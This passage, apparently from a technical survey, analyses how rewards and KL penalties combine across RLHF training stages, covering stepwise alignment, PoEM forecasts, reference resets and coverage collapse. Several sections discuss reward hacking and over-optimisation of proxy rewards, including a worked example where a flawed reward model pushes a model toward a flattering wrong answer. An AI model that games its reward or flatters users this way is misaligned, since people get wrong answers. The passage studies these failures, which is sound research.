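4. **β is positive and known.** With no KL penalty, r/β is undefined. The reasoning stage of Rufus-Air has no penalty, so the rule gives no prediction for it.
5. **The prediction concerns prompts that the stage trained on.** The formula treats every prompt separately. A stage trained only on maths problems contributes no term for a medical question, although it updates the same weights that answer the medical question.

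Developers might break premise 2 by penalising distance from several reference models at once, for example to keep a model close to both its latest version and the original. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum is then a weighted geometric mean of those models, reweighted according to the reward. If a stage splits its penalty equally between the previous stage's output and π_0, its optimum keeps only half of each earlier reward term. After three such stages, a term that was present before them is an eighth of its original size.

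In the three-response example, splitting stage 2's penalty in this way gives probabilities of 0.855, 0.069 and 0.077. Using the base model as the only reference gives 0.781, 0.104 and 0.115, the same result as skipping stage 1. The choice of reference model therefore determines whether early training has any effect on the optimum.

### How errors travel

Suppose stage 1 misses its optimum, and the odds of C relative to A end up ten times higher than the forecaster predicted. The odds between A and B match the prediction, and stage 2 then reaches its optimum exactly.

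| | C, predicted | C, actual | Odds of C to A, predicted | Odds of C to A, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.0074 | 0.074 |
| After stage 2 | 4.9% | 34% | 0.054 | 0.54 |

Stage 2 multiplies the odds of C to A by about 7.4, whatever they were before. The odds are therefore off by a factor of ten both before and after stage 2, but the error affects behaviour much more afterwards. A user would get the flattering wrong answer about a third of the time, instead of one time in twenty. The KL divergence of the actual model from the predicted one also rises from 0.07 to 0.42, although stage 2 introduced no new error.

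A formula in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* explains this growth. If a response has probability p, a small change in its reward changes p by about p(1 − p)/β times that amount. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny for a rare response and largest at p = 0.5, so the same reward error changes p more once a later stage has made the response common.

An error can therefore be too rare to notice after one stage and serious after the next. Suppose a forecaster expects some behaviour in one response per million, but the first stage leaves it at one in 100,000. A tester who samples 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The next stage then gives that behaviour a reward of 1 and all other responses a reward of 0, at β = 0.1, which multiplies the behaviour's odds by about 22,026. The forecaster now expects it in 2.2% of responses, but the actual rate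 is 18%.

Rare errors grow in real pipelines. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked high-confidence wrong answers across training stages, comparing short answers of similar length. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, the rate rose from 0.28% in the base model (63 errors) to 1.16% after SFT (258 errors). DPO and RLVR raised it further, and errors grew by up to 13.7 times across the model families in the study. This fits the pattern above but doesn't test the chaining rule, because SFT has no stated reward and the counts don't separate errors that a stage amplified from those it introduced.

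If a forecaster misjudges the reward gap by δ_i at each stage i, the errors add, and the final log-odds are off by Σ δ_i/β_i. An error of 0.1 in the gap at one stage changes the odds by a factor of 1.1 if β = 1 and by a factor of 2.7 if β = 0.1.

Researchers knew about similar sums in reinforcement learning before it was widely applied to language models. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) studies algorithms that penalise each new policy for moving away from the previous one. It shows that such a policy implicitly depends on an average of all its past estimates of the future reward from each action, so random errors in the estimates can cancel instead of accumulating. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) extends the analysis to penalties that change from round to round. Each round's error is divided by that round's penalty strength before it enters the sum, just as r_i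 is divided by β_i.

A training pipeline benefits less from this averaging. The older algorithms repeatedly estimate closely related quantities, so the signal builds up faster than the noise. A pipeline may reward a given behaviour in only one of its eight stages, so that stage's error can't be averaged with others. Suppose each stage adds an error of about 0.5 to the predicted log-odds. If the errors are independent, they typically combine to about 1.4, which changes the odds by a factor of about 4. If they all have the same sign, they add up to about 4, which changes the odds by a factor of about 55.

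Errors from different stages could realistically add up instead of cancelling. For example, if several stages use reward models that overrate long answers, each stage pushes the model towards longer answers. *StaQ* (2025) raises a related problem for ordinary reinforcement learning, where successive estimates often come from the same network and overlapping data, so their errors are correlated. In its tests on simple environments, averaging the estimates still brought the error below that of the latest one. But we can't tell from these small tests how much cancellation to expect in a language model pipeline, where every stage inherits the previous stage's network.

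### Stepwise alignment

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses the chaining rule as a training method. The goal is the most helpful model whose average safety score stays above a threshold. With r for helpfulness and g for safety, this means maximising r + λg with a KL penalty, where the weight λ is large enough to meet the threshold. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r + λg)/β).

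Their first theorem splits that exponential into two factors. The optimum for both goals is the helpfulness-only optimum, reweighted by exp(λg/β). Developers can therefore train for helpfulness first, make the result the new reference model, and then train for safety with a penalty strength of β/λ. They can use a different dataset and algorithm for each stage.

To handle several safety goals, Wachi and colleagues define an alignment operator, which takes a policy π and returns the policy reweighted by a function f:

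T_f π(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x, y)/β) / Z_f(x; π)

Here Z_f(x; π) makes the probabilities sum to one. Their general theorem is that applying the operator for λ_1g_1, then λ_2g_2, and so on up to λ_ng_n, turns the helpfulness optimum into the optimum for all the goals together. They note that the order doesn't matter.

They also point out that the theorem holds only for the usual direction of KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref). If the direction is reversed, the optimum is β π_ref/(c − r), where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since c depends on the reference model, the same reward changes the odds by different amounts for different reference models, so the stages can no longer be combined by adding their rewards.

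Two further theorems bound the lost performance and safety violations caused by errors in estimating r, g or λ, assuming both rewards are linear functions of known features. The bounds grow exponentially with the combined error divided by β. The errors from the two goals add inside the exponent, as they do in the sum above. With a combined error of 0.1, the exponential factor is 7.4 at β = 0.1 but about 485 million at β = 0.01, so the bounds guarantee almost nothing when the penalty is weak.

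For their main experiments, Wachi and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and used a dataset in which experts ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts for harmlessness. The table gives win rates for the DPO runs and for Safe RLHF, an earlier method that fits separate reward and safety models and optimises for both together.

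| Training | β in each stage | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1, then 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1, then 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1, then 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1, then 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
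| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01, then 0.1 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01, then 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Safe RLHF | not comparable | 59.6% | 69.2% |

This works well in practice. Three of the four models trained for helpfulness and then safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Lowering β in the safety stage mostly traded helpfulness for harmlessness, as expected when the safety term gets more weight. Results were similar with two other starting models, Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The first stage made them more helpful but less harmless, and the second restored their harmlessness.

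The best check of the chaining rule is a pair of runs that train for helpfulness and safety in opposite orders, with a penalty of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety in both. Under the rule, the two runs should produce identical models. Their win rates differ by 4.5 points on helpfulness and 1.4 on harmlessness. The helpfulness gap is about six of the 129 prompts, so chance could explain it. The result is consistent with the rule, but models with similar win rates can still give quite different answers.

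Other results fit the rule less well. Nearly every plausible answer to an ordinary question is harmless, so these answers should all get about the same safety reward, and the safety stage should leave helpfulness almost unchanged. Yet helpfulness fell from 79.2% to 62.7% at the lowest β. This is probably because training on risky prompts also changed the network's answers to ordinary ones, an effect that premise 5 excludes from the rule.

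The choice of algorithm also mattered. Wachi and colleagues replaced DPO in the safety stage with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. At a β of 0.01, harmlessness was 45.4% with KTO, lower than in the starting model, compared with 79.3% with DPO. They guess that KTO doesn't suit safety training, but do not establish why.

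The clearest failure is the run with safety first and a β of 0.01 in both stages. It gives the helpfulness reward ten times the weight it has in the run that used 0.1 for the second stage, so the model should have become more helpful. But its helpfulness win rate dropped to 42.8%, below its rate before any of this training. Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward could produce this drop even at the exact optimum. Wachi and colleagues instead suggest that the network couldn't represent the target distribution or that DPO failed to reach it, either of which would violate premise 1.

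## How well the formula predicts models that were actually trained

The first premise of the chaining rule is that every stage reaches its optimum. Nobody can compute that optimum for a real language model, so researchers test the premise indirectly. They use the formula to predict one model from other trained models, then train that model and compare it with the prediction.

### Combining trained models instead of retraining

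The simplest prediction of this kind concerns β. At the optimum, a response's log-ratio is r/β minus a constant for the prompt, so halving β should double the gap between any two log-ratios. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, take one model trained at penalty strength β and predict the model that training at β/λ would have produced:

π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) [π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]^λ

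They checked this by also training models at the other penalty strengths. When the reward depended only on whether a summary's length fell in a set range, the predicted and retrained models produced summaries with similar length distributions. On Reddit summaries, they used a model trained at β = 0.1 to predict models at values from 0.2 down to 0.01. The predicted and retrained models had similar win rates under a language model judge, even at the low end of that range.

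*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines models trained on different rewards by adding their log-probabilities, using weights the user chooses, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Shi and colleagues compared this combination with models retrained on the weighted reward. The combination generally scored higher than retraining on Reddit summaries, but lower when balancing harmlessness against humour. The two methods would have scored the same if every model had been at its optimum.

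They also prove that small errors cause only a small loss in the combined policy. If no response's log-probability is more than L from its value at the optimum, and the KL divergence of the reference model from each policy is at most C, the combined policy loses at most 2e^C × L. But the condition on log-probabilities covers every possible response, so nobody can verify it for a language model.

In both methods, a person sets the weights. Neither starts from a new reward and forecasts what training on it would do.

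### How PoEM makes a forecast

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do start from a new reward. PoEM stands for Product of Experts Mixing, and the experts are copies of one reference model, each trained on a different reward. Suppose the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, r_new = Σ α_k r_k, and all the training uses the same β. The reweighting formula then gives

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( Σ_k α_k × log-ratio of y under expert k )

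The log-ratios add, as they do in the chaining rule. If one expert multiplies the odds of one response over another by 4, a second multiplies them by 9, and the new reward is the average of their two rewards, the predicted multiplier is √4 × √9 = 6.

To find the weights, Hamidieh and colleagues sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and score them with the new reward. For each prompt, they subtract the average from the scores and from each expert's log-ratios, which removes the unknown constant log Z. They then use linear regression to find the weights α_k that make β Σ α_k × (log-ratio) best match the scores. This method requires the experts but not the rewards used to train them. With four responses per prompt, about 100 prompts gave nearly the same weights as the full set.

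Sampling from the product exactly would require a sum over all possible responses. PoEM instead builds a response one token at a time, as the two earlier methods do. At each position, it adds the weighted log-ratios for the next token to the reference model's log-probabilities and rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. This approximation doesn't account for whether the experts will agree or conflict later in the response.

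### Forecasts for combined rewards

Most of the experts are adapters on Qwen3-0.6B. Hamidieh and colleagues trained the experts with three algorithms: DPO; proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF; and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They also trained a target model directly for each new reward. They trained some targets twice to see how much the results of reinforcement learning vary by chance.

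On MATH, a set of contest problems, one expert learned to answer correctly and another to keep its responses short. For three mixtures of the two rewards, PoEM came within 1.3 percentage points of the target's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single expert was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

A tool-calling test used the larger Qwen3-1.7B, with rewards for correct calls and for brief reasoning beforehand. PoEM matched the target's reasoning length when brevity had a small weight, but its reasoning was shorter than the target's when the weight was large.

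The table shows median results for four further sets of experts. A reward error of 0 means the prediction gained as much reward as the target, and 1 means it was as far off as the reference model. Relative KL is the target's divergence from the prediction divided by its divergence from the reference model, so a value below 1 means the prediction is closer to the target than the reference model is.

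| Experts | Targets | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, true weights | Reward error, second training run | Relative KL, true weights | Prediction closer than reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 20 text-style rewards | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, the same 20 rewards | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four reward models | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | – | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
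| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | – | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

The text-style rewards are simple formulas for properties such as formality, readability and variety of vocabulary, and each target combines 2 to 16 of them. The second-run figure for GRPO covers only nine targets. On those, PoEM with the true weights had the same median error as the second run, but the second run was closer on six.

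Reward error is a fairly weak test, because a policy can earn the same reward as the target while behaving differently. On the GRPO targets, using only the expert with the largest weight gave about as low a reward error as the formula did. The KL results are more impressive. A relative KL of 0.24 means the predicted policy's divergence from the target was about a quarter of the reference model's.

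The shortcut in decoding did little harm. Hamidieh and colleagues reweighted PoEM's samples to recover the exact product for three GRPO targets, using two settings for each, and the average reward barely changed. In all six cases, the exact product was farther from the trained target than the shortcut was. This is somewhat at odds with the theory, which treats the exact product as the correct prediction.

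### The unknown effective β

The GRPO and DPO results in the table depend on a correction for reward scale. In its standard form, GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and DPO uses only which of two responses was preferred. Multiplying the reward by ten therefore has no effect on either method, but in the reweighting formula it is equivalent to dividing β by ten.

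The formula needs a correction for GRPO's reward scaling when rewards are averaged. Suppose two unrelated rewards each have a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the formula predicts that training on it will move the model about 0.71 times as far as training on either reward alone. But GRPO scales the average back up to a standard deviation of 1, so the target moves the full distance. With 16 unrelated rewards, the uncorrected formula would predict only a quarter of that distance.

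Hamidieh and colleagues fix this by multiplying the combined log-ratio by a strength γ, which is equivalent to replacing β with β/γ. They calculate γ from the size and overlap of the experts' log-ratios on the reference model's responses, without using the target, so the result is still a forecast. With the correction, PoEM recovered 83% to 100% of the targets' reward gain on these two sets of experts.

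The PPO experts needed no correction, because that training recipe keeps the reward's scale. Their 11 targets are the closest test of the formula as derived, and PoEM beat the reference model on all of them. Even in that test, β wasn't fixed, because the training program adjusted it to keep the KL divergence near a chosen level. The MATH experts also kept the reward's scale, but PoEM's predictions for them used the correction anyway, so the 1.3-point result supports the corrected method more than the formula itself.

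Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for large groups, dividing the reward by its standard deviation σ has the same effect as using a penalty strength of βσ. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). If the configuration file sets β to 0.04, the effective value is 0.02 on a prompt that the model solves half the time, but only 0.004 on one it solves 1% of the time. A forecaster who uses the β in the file therefore has the wrong value for nearly every prompt, and the effective value changes as the model improves.

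They found a second difference in the penalty. GRPO estimates the KL divergence in a way that, once training settles, pushes the policy as if the penalty were KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the usual direction. Wachi and colleagues had shown that stages with the reversed penalty can't be combined by adding their rewards. Let a be a response's reward above the policy's average, measured in standard deviations. Under GRPO, the response's probability ends up multiplied by

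1 / (1 − a/β)

instead of by a factor proportional to exp(a/β). For a/β = 0.1, the reciprocal gives 1.11 and the exponential gives 1.11 too. For a/β = 0.9, they give 10 and 2.5. Vojnovic and Yun show that the usual formula returns if developers correct the penalty and stop dividing by σ.

The text-style GRPO experts had both features, yet their log-ratios added well, probably because 28 training steps didn't change the models very much. For small changes the two expressions agree, and small changes add under almost any smooth training method, with or without a KL penalty.

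### Additive without being optimal

PoEM can predict accurately even if no model has reached its optimum, because it adds the log-ratios that training produced. Suppose every run, including the target's, stops when its log-ratios are 30% of their optimal size. The experts' weighted sum is then also 30% of its optimal size, so it matches the target perfectly. Log-ratios predicted from the rewards and β alone would be more than three times too large.

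The MATH runs almost certainly stopped before reaching the optimum. They used β = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^100, or about 10^43. A model at that optimum would solve nearly every training problem that the reference model had even a remote chance of solving. A hundred training steps are very unlikely to have taken a 0.6-billion-parameter model that far.

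Hamidieh and colleagues also report that the log-ratios of the 20 GRPO experts varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. At the optimum, the log-ratios should vary along as many directions as the rewards, because the two differ only by a factor of β after each prompt's average is subtracted.

A test on ten PPO experts, trained on reward models from different groups, led to the same conclusion. The researchers tried to reconstruct each expert's log-ratios from those of the other nine, and each reward from the other nine rewards. If the experts had reached the optimum, the two reconstructions would have worked equally well, but the log-ratios of the other experts explained 88% of the variation in the median case, while the other rewards explained 50%.

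So training stopped partway along the path to each optimum, and it also replaced some of the changes specific to each reward with changes that many rewards share. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that only a few of the reference model's tendencies may be easy to strengthen, or that different rewards may favour some of the same useful behaviours. Either would help a forecaster who can measure a collection of trained models, but would make prediction harder for one who has only π_0 and a list of rewards, which is the situation the chaining rule was supposed to handle.

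### Why DPO came out worse

PoEM predicted the reward about as well with the DPO experts as it did with GRPO, but it did not predict the policy. The median relative KL was 1.05, so the typical prediction was slightly farther from the trained model than the reference model was.

This fits the weakness of the DPO loss, which constrains only the odds within each training pair. A DPO-trained model may therefore become more readable, as intended, but also change in ways that the reward doesn't determine, and those other changes needn't be additive.

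Unlimited preference data doesn't guarantee the right answer either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which people's preferences stay fixed, but DPO reaches either the desired policy or the opposite one depending on how often people compare each pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under an implicit assumption. When that assumption fails, DPO still improves the preferred response's advantage relative to the reference model, but it no longer makes the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as RLHF.

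For a pipeline with DPO stages, the forecaster needs to know which pairs people compared as well as what they prefer. The sum of the stages' rewards might still give a reasonable forecast of average scores.

Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the poor result to training on fixed data, whereas GRPO and PPO train on the model's own responses. That is plausible, but the amount of training also differed. The DPO experts made six passes over about 18,000 pairs, while the GRPO experts trained for 28 steps. The DPO models may have failed to add partly because they had more training.

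### Rewards that the experts don't span

A new reward usually isn't a weighted sum of old ones. PoEM then uses a coverage score to judge whether a forecast is worth making. After fitting the weights on some prompts, it checks how well they predict the new reward on others:

coverage = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared variation in the reward)

Both quantities use rewards with each prompt's average subtracted. A score of 1 means the experts' log-ratios fully explain how the reward ranks the responses, and a score of 0 means they explain none of it.

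To test the score, Hamidieh and colleagues held out one expert at a time and predicted it from the others, making 50 predictions. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended no closer to the target than the reference model. Of the 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage. All three high-coverage failures involved DPO.

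The score is clearly informative, but this definition of failure is lenient because a prediction passes if it does well on either measure. The typical high-coverage forecast for GRPO recovered 55% of the reward gain, compared with 22% for low coverage. High coverage meant a score above 0.3, a threshold taken from earlier tests on the same experts. None of the ten PPO experts reached it, so the researchers split their scores at the median instead. In another set of PPO experts, coverage was near zero, but the forecasts still recovered 56% to 83% of the gain. The score is useful for ranking rewards within one set of experts but unreliable for comparing them across sets.

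PoEM did best when it forecast training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using experts trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. It recovered all of the reward gain, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the target than a second training run was. However, the five smaller models had learned from the same preference data as the large one. With nine experts trained on other groups' reward models, PoEM recovered 60% of the gain.

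### From side-by-side training to a sequence

All of PoEM's experts start from the same reference model, but each stage of a pipeline starts from the previous stage's output. This makes no difference if training reaches the optimum. If it doesn't, the first stage changes which responses the model samples, and so what the second stage can learn from. Hamidieh and colleagues didn't test this directly by training a model on one reward and then another, resetting the reference model in between, and comparing it with the sum of log-ratios from two separate runs. They also used the same prompts for every expert within a set, while real stages usually have their own, and they didn't test larger models or longer training.

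The PoEM paper says that a forecast would be most valuable for previewing effects the reward doesn't measure, such as damage to unrelated abilities, but it doesn't test whether PoEM can do this. Rare failures are especially hard to predict because coverage is an average over sampled responses. A response that exploits the new reward but never appears in the sample doesn't affect the score, though training could still find it and make it common.

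## Reference models that change during or between stages

Developers often deliberately break the second and third premises of the chaining rule. The second is that each stage measures KL divergence from the previous stage's output and keeps that reference fixed. The third is that the forecaster knows each stage's reward beforehand.

The initial weights for a stage nearly always come from the latest checkpoint. The reference model can be that same checkpoint, an older model, or a copy that the training program replaces as it runs. Only the reference model appears in the reweighting formula, so the initial weights do not affect the optimum.

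### Three references for the same stage

In the earlier three-response example, stage 1 rewards the correct answer A, and stage 2 overrates C, a wrong answer that flatters the user. The table gives the result of stage 2 for different references, assuming that training reaches the optimum before each replacement of the reference.

| Reference model in stage 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1's output, fixed | 0.906 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
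| Base model, fixed | 0.781 | 0.104 | 0.115 |
| Stage 1's output, then the current policy | 0.710 | 0.005 | 0.285 |
| The same, with a second replacement | 0.252 | 0.0002 | 0.748 |

With the base model as the reference, stage 1 disappears from the optimum. An identity that holds for any policy π shows how this happens:

KL(π ‖ π_0) = KL(π ‖ π_1) + E_π[log(π_1/π_0)]

If stage 1 reached its optimum, log(π_1/π_0) equals r_1/β_1 minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Penalising KL divergence from π_0 in stage 2 is therefore equivalent to penalising it from π_1 and changing the reward to r_2 − (β_2/β_1) r_1. Stage 2 then trains against the first reward until it has cancelled the effect of stage 1. In the example, the subtracted term lowers A's reward in stage 2 from 1 to 0.5.

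If the original model remains the reference in stage 2, the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the model from before stage 1, so it penalizes what stage 1 taught as drift. If stage 2 stops early, some of that teaching survives, because the weights started at π_1 and haven't moved all the way back.

Replacing the reference during stage 2 has the opposite effect. Stage 1's contribution stays in the sum, and each replacement lets stage 2 add its contribution again. Each round adds 2 to the log-odds of C over A, so C overtakes A in the third round. For the chaining rule to apply, each of the three rounds has to be counted as a separate stage, even though a configuration file would list them as one.

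### KL divergences don't add up

Log-ratios add from stage to stage, but KL divergences do not. Setting π to π_2 in the identity gives

KL(π_2 ‖ π_0) = KL(π_2 ‖ π_1) + E_π2[log(π_1/π_0)]

The last term averages over responses from π_2, whereas stage 1's own divergence, KL(π_1‖π_0), averages over responses from π_1. In the example with the usual reference, the divergences for the two stages are 0.111 and 0.225, which sum to 0.336, but the final model's divergence from the base model is 0.512. The last term is 0.286 instead of 0.111 because stage 2 further increased the probability of A, which stage 1 had already raised.

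The total can also be smaller than the sum. If stage 2 exactly reversed stage 1, the KL divergences for the two stages would be 0.111 and 0.120, but the total would be zero.

Repeated training on the same reward makes the gap much larger. If rewards follow a bell curve, as in the earlier calculation, and each round reaches its optimum, every round has the same divergence from its reference. But after k rounds, the divergence from the original model is k² times that amount. For example, if each of ten rounds has a divergence of 1, the divergences add up to 10, but the finished model's divergence from the original is 100. Small KL divergences in every stage's log therefore don't show that the finished model is close to the base model, so developers have to measure that divergence directly.

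### The reset equivalence and a test of it

A reference reset replaces the reference model with the current policy during training. If the reward and β stay the same throughout, the chaining rule adds the same term k times:

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(k r(x, y)/β) = π_0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/(β/k))

So k rounds at β have the same optimum as a single round at β/k with the original reference. Unlike most consequences of the chaining rule, this is easy to test because both runs use the same reward and prompts.

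In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the test on summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model served as the gold reward and labelled the pairs of summaries used to train a smaller proxy reward model. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. The other used β = 0.06, a fifth as much, with no resets. The two should match after five rounds, or 1,000 steps, though the researchers compared them at step 1,200.

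The proxy rewards were roughly similar at that point, as the equivalence predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Identical policies would earn the same gold reward, so these policies must have been different. If the researchers had measured only the proxy reward they trained on, the prediction would have seemed to hold.

Either at least one run had not reached its optimum, or the penalty differed slightly from the one in the formula. Their version of GRPO avoids one of the two problems that Vojnovic and Yun found, because it doesn't divide rewards by the standard deviation. But the training software they used probably estimates KL divergence in the way that acts like the reversed penalty. If so, the equivalence would not be exact even at the optimum.

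They also compared the methods with β tuned separately for each. The table shows how often the gold reward model preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Model | SFT only | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

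These results show that resets are useful, but they test the equivalence only indirectly because the penalties weren't matched. A sweep over β for Pythia 1B tests it more directly. No value of β with a fixed reference matched the resets, although the equivalence implies that some weaker penalty should.

The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i. In theory, this gives the same optimum as resetting the reference every round. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. They attribute the gap to the fact that the reset penalty keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which a penalty centred on the original model can't do.

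### Why resets might find better policies

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the extra gold reward to the shape of the reward around the trained policy. A small change to the weights loses a lot of reward at a sharp maximum but little at a flat one. They argue that sharp maxima tend to come from errors in the proxy. If the gold reward changes smoothly between similar responses, a proxy that scores two nearly identical responses very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

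Gradient training tends to drift towards flatter regions if it continues after the reward has levelled off. In the Pythia 1B run, each reset made the gradients jump in size and the reward rise quickly. Once the reward stabilised, the gradients shrank, and so did the sharpness, which the researchers estimated by perturbing the weights 32 times and recording the largest loss of reward. The proxy's errors on the policy's current responses also fell, so the next round began in a region where the proxy was more reliable.

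This is plausible, but the proof treats responses as points in a continuous space, and text is discrete. The researchers also admit that a proxy could have a flat maximum in the wrong place. Better support comes from an experiment in which they replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on large gradients. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this gave Qwen 2.5 3B a win rate of 59.2%, compared with 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 49.2% with resets.

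In the same experiment, however, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference on AlpacaFarm only for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and slightly worse for the two larger ones.

This explanation depends on the path training takes, which is a problem for a forecaster. In runs of 1,500 steps, longer rounds generally gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. But in the formula, once training has converged, only the number of rounds matters, not their length.

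### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason for resets, which applies even if the reward is perfect. They define a policy's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get a response with the highest possible reward. A good base model needs only a few. Training can make the best responses much rarer while the average reward keeps rising, which they call coverage collapse.

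The cause lies in how REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, makes its updates. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable score per response, and a higher score means a higher probability. Each step changes a response's score by

learning rate × its probability × (its reward − the average reward)

A common response therefore gets a larger update than a rare one with a similar reward. For example, suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 7%, a second has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and a third has a reward of 0 and a probability of 33%. The average reward is 0.61. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises the best response's score by 0.027 and the second's by 0.174. The average reward rises to 0.68, but the best response's probability falls to 6.8%.

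At every positive β, the reweighting formula's optimum gives the best response a higher probability than the reference model does. A stage that stops early may instead have lowered that probability, moving away from the optimum. A forecast that assumes training covered part of the distance to the optimum would then predict a change in the wrong direction.

The loss is small in this example, but Huang and colleagues construct a case where it is very large. The base model needs at most six samples to find a best response, and the algorithm uses exact gradients, so noise has no effect. Even so, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the highest reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. As a mediocre response becomes dominant, the average reward approaches that response's reward. By then, the best response is rare and only slightly better than average, so its updates almost vanish and training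 reaches a long plateau.

A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent coverage from collapsing. To let the policy get within ε of the highest reward, the penalty's coefficient β must be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed. A stronger penalty would preserve coverage but hold the policy too close to the base model to get within ε of the highest reward.

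Resets avoid the dilemma. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy near its current reference and makes the round's problem easier to solve. The improvements then accumulate. If every round reaches its optimum, the shortfall in reward after k rounds is at most

β log(C)/k

where C is the average number of samples the base model needs. With β = 1 and C = 6, 18 rounds guarantee a shortfall below 0.1, and 180 rounds one below 0.01. The best responses also become more likely in every round.

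Real rounds miss their targets, and the errors compound. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same guarantee survives if the KL divergence of each round's policy from its target stays below

1 / (64 C k² log(ek))

They also show that for most prompts, the policy then produces a best response at least half as often as the base model throughout training. But with C = 6, the tolerance is only about 0.000013 for eight rounds and 0.00000005 for a hundred. Even the first figure is roughly ten thousand times smaller than the divergences between stages in the three-response example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so resets may work well without meeting it. Still, it suggests that a worst-case forecast across many rounds can tolerate very little error.

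Their full guarantees on training time also assume that the network's internal features stay frozen and that the reward is a linear function of them. Post-training a language model normally changes those features.

The theorem guarantees convergence to the highest measured reward. This is good when the reward comes from a reliable test, but less so when it comes from a flawed reward model. In the three-response example, the flattering answer C has the highest reward in stage 2, so with enough resets the model would give that answer almost every time.

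### Penalised and unpenalised targets

Training with a fixed reference therefore has a different target from training with a moving one. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) call the fixed-reference target KL-regularised. Its optimum remains the original model reweighted by exp(r/β), however many rounds the developer runs. If the reference is updated to the latest policy after every round, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total, and the policy moves towards the highest reward regardless of how far that is from the original model.

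They suggest choosing between a fixed and a moving reference based on the developer's priorities. A fixed reference helps the model keep its abilities on other tasks, while a moving one allows larger gains on the task being trained.

The second target is unpenalised only in the limit of infinitely many resets. Three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at about 0.033, which is still penalised. Even in that limit, the original model affects the result, because responses that tie for the highest reward keep their original odds relative to one another.

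Published recipes show that this analysis applies only loosely to large training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT, used a β of 0.001 and reset the reference model every 400 steps over a 10,400-step run. Those 26 rounds can't simply be treated as a single round at β/26, because the whole run made only 1.6 passes through the training prompts. Each round covered about 6% of a pass, so a typical prompt came up in one or two rounds. The reward for that prompt therefore enters the sum once or twice, and the other rounds affected its answers only through the shared weights.

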